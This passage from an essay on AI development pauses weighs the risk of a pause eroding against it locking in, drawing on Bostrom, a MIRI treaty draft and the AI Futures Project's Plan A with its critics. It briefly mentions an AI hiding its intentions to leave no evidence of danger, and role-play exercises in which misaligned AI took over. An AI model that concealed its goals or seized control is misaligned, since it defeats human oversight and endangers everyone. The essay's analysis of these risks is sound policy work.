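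Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for a pause that one authority controls than for a pause in one of several competing countries.

### What the rule covers

People will resist a pause less if they can keep the AI they already use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would let them do so. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, possibly for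 decades, but current applications would stay available. Keeping them available should make the treaty easier to sustain. It could also keep the treaty in force after it is no longer needed, because users would be missing only future applications that they couldn't identify.

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold from losing force by having it fall automatically as training becomes more efficient. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²² within five years. That is roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the rule would cover many small firms and university laboratories.

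Exempting security agencies from a restriction can help it last by removing a powerful opponent, but it also lets the armed forces go on building the systems that made the restriction necessary. Civilians might go without better medicine for decades and be no safer. Bostrom also fears that such an exemption would mean more destructive uses of AI, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

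### How many countries take part

Bostrom thinks a pause by one leading company is the least likely kind to become a ban, because it loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. Such a pause is also short because, as he notes, the leading developers are at most a few months apart.

A government can impose a longer pause, but that pause is also more likely to last too long. Bostrom thinks officials would probably find a pause fairly easy to lift if they had adopted it for technical reasons. They might not dare to lift one that came from a mass movement that made the whole idea of superintelligence shameful.

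A worldwide ban with strict enforcement carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Each major country that joins leaves one fewer rival that might force the others to abandon the ban, and one fewer place where people could see that the danger had passed or how much richer they would be without the ban. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which two evenly matched countries suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

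### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a long slowdown is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan rather than predicting it, and gives it or something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

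Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours that the main aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Under the plan, development stops completely twice. The first pause lasts about six months in 2029, while the two countries set up inspections. The second comes in the 2030s, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts and researchers cannot yet control anything stronger. This second pause may continue indefinitely if researchers don't solve alignment.

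Between these pauses, companies keep training better models in monitored data centres and publish their research methods. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Some limits would also tighten if circumstances changed. For instance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips seemed likely to double, governments might require permits for them or have manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI.

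The AI Futures Project chose this timetable because it expects restrictions to erode. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of Plan A, notes in his introduction that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The group also estimates that a country could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips and use them to build dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Alexander concludes that the two countries in the agreement should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

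Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown mainly because he thinks a shutdown would collapse and AI development would then resume at full speed. If he became convinced that countries could keep agreements stable for decades, he would favour something much closer to a shutdown. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, already favours this. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as doubting that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the plan might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down.

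### Sharing the gains

Plan A is a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race. Under it, output roughly doubles every year in the 2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. Governments cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and selling tradeable permits for it. Without a cap, differences in growth between countries could endanger the deal. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's economy would become nine times larger relative to China's within a decade.

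The permits pay for a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. This could greatly reduce the pressure to end the slowdown, because people would be getting much richer every year and receiving a payment that depended on the agreement. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth fund since 1982. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters there rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government, although lawmakers have since reduced the payments.

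The dividend rises with the amount of computing power, though, so it gives people a reason to defend the data centres but not the limit on how capable the AI in them may become. A voter might oppose the limit if she believed that lifting it would double her payment.

The plan also depends on the boom happening. Paying $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of current US output. If AI raised growth only to the 4 or 5 per cent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, the government could not afford the payments. Alexander accepts that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan matters little.

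### Would Plan A hold?

If the agreement collapsed in the 2030s, America and China would have far more chips for a race than they had when it began. To deal with this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war. Either could also disable the other's chips remotely.

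Tom Davidson doubts this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he notes that computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 under the plan, then another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would take a year at the start of the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

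To stop a cheating country from rebuilding, its rival would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, and would expect the same in return. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of both economies. Davidson notes that Nvidia got export controls on its chips loosened, and expects far greater pressure against destroying nearly everything a country owns. The erosion argument therefore applies to the plan's own enforcement too. Faster growth under Plan A gives people less reason to end the agreement, but it also makes the threat that protects the agreement less credible.

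Davidson leans towards stopping the construction of chips and data centres first, while allowing gradual improvements in software. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but replies that governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm. He also wants the extra computing power for safety work. Davidson answers that a government can easily move from his approach to Plan A by building more data centres later, whereas moving the other way would mean demolishing them. Davidson's order seems safer, because owners fight hard to keep what they have already built.

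Another objection is that the two governments have not agreed how to settle disputes. In the plan's own example, Chinese regulators approve a new training method in 2031 and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither country would leave its economy vulnerable to a rival without clearer procedures. A reply from the Plan A side invited better proposals and argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one.

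Dave Friedman makes a broader version of this criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. America and China may both fear uncontrolled AI but still disagree about who should lead. Sharing research would appeal to China for the same reason it would alarm Washington. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He would start with limited inspections, a waiting period before withdrawal and narrow promises that either country could reverse.

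American elections could also end an agreement. One that began in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, it would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both, before counting any change of policy in Beijing. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises based on Plan A. In roughly two of them, governments cut computing power without checking how companies used the rest, and researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These exercises illustrate how a pause could last for years and achieve almost nothing, though there were too few to estimate how likely that is.

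### Bostrom's list of failures

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several are forms of erosion. Work could move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or governments that had signed an agreement could cheat. A pause could also last until ordinary home computers were powerful enough to run dangerous AI, after which nobody could enforce it.

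Restrictions can also create lock-in. A short pause could become a permanent ban, or officials could keep extending it without admitting that it was permanent. The surveillance needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. Badly designed rules could also add paperwork and delay useful products without reducing the danger.

A pause that comes too early can also weaken later ones, because people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when they need it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after human-level AI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best pause begins at that point and lasts for months or a few years.

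### Which error to guard against first

A legislator with enough influence to add only one safeguard has to decide which error worries her more. Suppose the restriction is certain either to lock in, with probability q, or to erode. Lock-in would cost C, and erosion would cost k times as much. The expected loss from lock-in is larger when:

qC > (1 − q)kC

which simplifies to:

q > k / (1 + k)

If erosion is four times as costly as lock-in, k is 4, and guarding against lock-in should come first only when lock-in is more than 80 per cent likely. Other ratios give very different answers:

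| Cost of erosion compared with lock-in | Guard against lock-in first if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice | 67% |
| Four times | 80% |
| Ten times | 91% |
| A hundred times | 99% |

The legislator can still compare erosion with lock-in even if the restriction might also end at about the right time. If erosion would do four times as much harm as lock-in, lock-in deserves attention first only if it is more than four times as likely.

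How bad lock-in is compared with erosion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who are alive today, and assumes they have about 40 years left without superintelligence but would have 1,400 with it if all went well. Suppose a well-run pause would cut the chance that superintelligence kills everyone from 20 to 5 per cent. If the pause eroded before it reduced the risk, each person would lose 210 years of expected life. If it became permanent, each would lose about 1,290. Lock-in would then be about six times as bad as erosion, and guarding against it should come first if it were more than 14 per cent likely. If lock-in meant a twenty-year delay instead of a permanent ban, that threshold would rise to about 29 per cent.

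Someone who also cares about future generations could easily reach the opposite conclusion. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a century-long lock-in would only delay the benefits of AI. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still want different safeguards.

The safeguards may also differ in how well they work. For example, a sunset clause might prevent half of all lock-ins, while a treaty might prevent only a tenth of erosions. The sunset clause should then come first if lock-in is more than 44 per cent likely, even if erosion would do four times as much harm.

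### When one remedy causes the other problem

People who fear lock-in usually want sunset clauses, review dates and a clear test for lifting the restriction. Those who fear erosion want treaties, inspections and a pause that starts when it will do the most good. Most of these remedies make the opposite error more likely:

| Remedy | Error it guards against | How it could cause the other error |
|---|---|---|
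| Sunset clause | Lock-in | Opponents need to block only one renewal |
| Making regulators prove the danger again after some years | Lock-in | An AI that hides its intentions may leave no evidence |
| Treaty with inspections | Erosion | No country is left to show that the danger has passed |
| Threshold that tightens automatically | Erosion | The rule spreads to small firms and universities |
| Waiting to pause until AI is more dangerous | Erosion | A frightened public may not let officials lift the pause |

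New START was a treaty with a sunset clause. It ran for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five, which America and Russia used in 2021. When it expired in February 2026, its legal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals ended, though the weapons were no less dangerous. Relations were so bad by then that the two governments might have abandoned the treaty anyway, but the fixed date meant neither had to take responsibility for ending it.

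Safeguards that look sensible can therefore do more harm than good. If a sunset clause cut the chance of lock-in by ten percentage points but raised the chance of erosion by three, anyone who considered erosion four times as bad as lock-in would judge the clause harmful on balance.

Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by making renewal easier. In the example of the evenly divided government, a pause had a one-in-eight chance of surviving when the House, the Senate and the president all had to renew it. If the law let the president alone extend it for two years, the chance would be one in two. If the law allowed at most two such extensions, the pause would still end after six years unless Congress voted to continue it.
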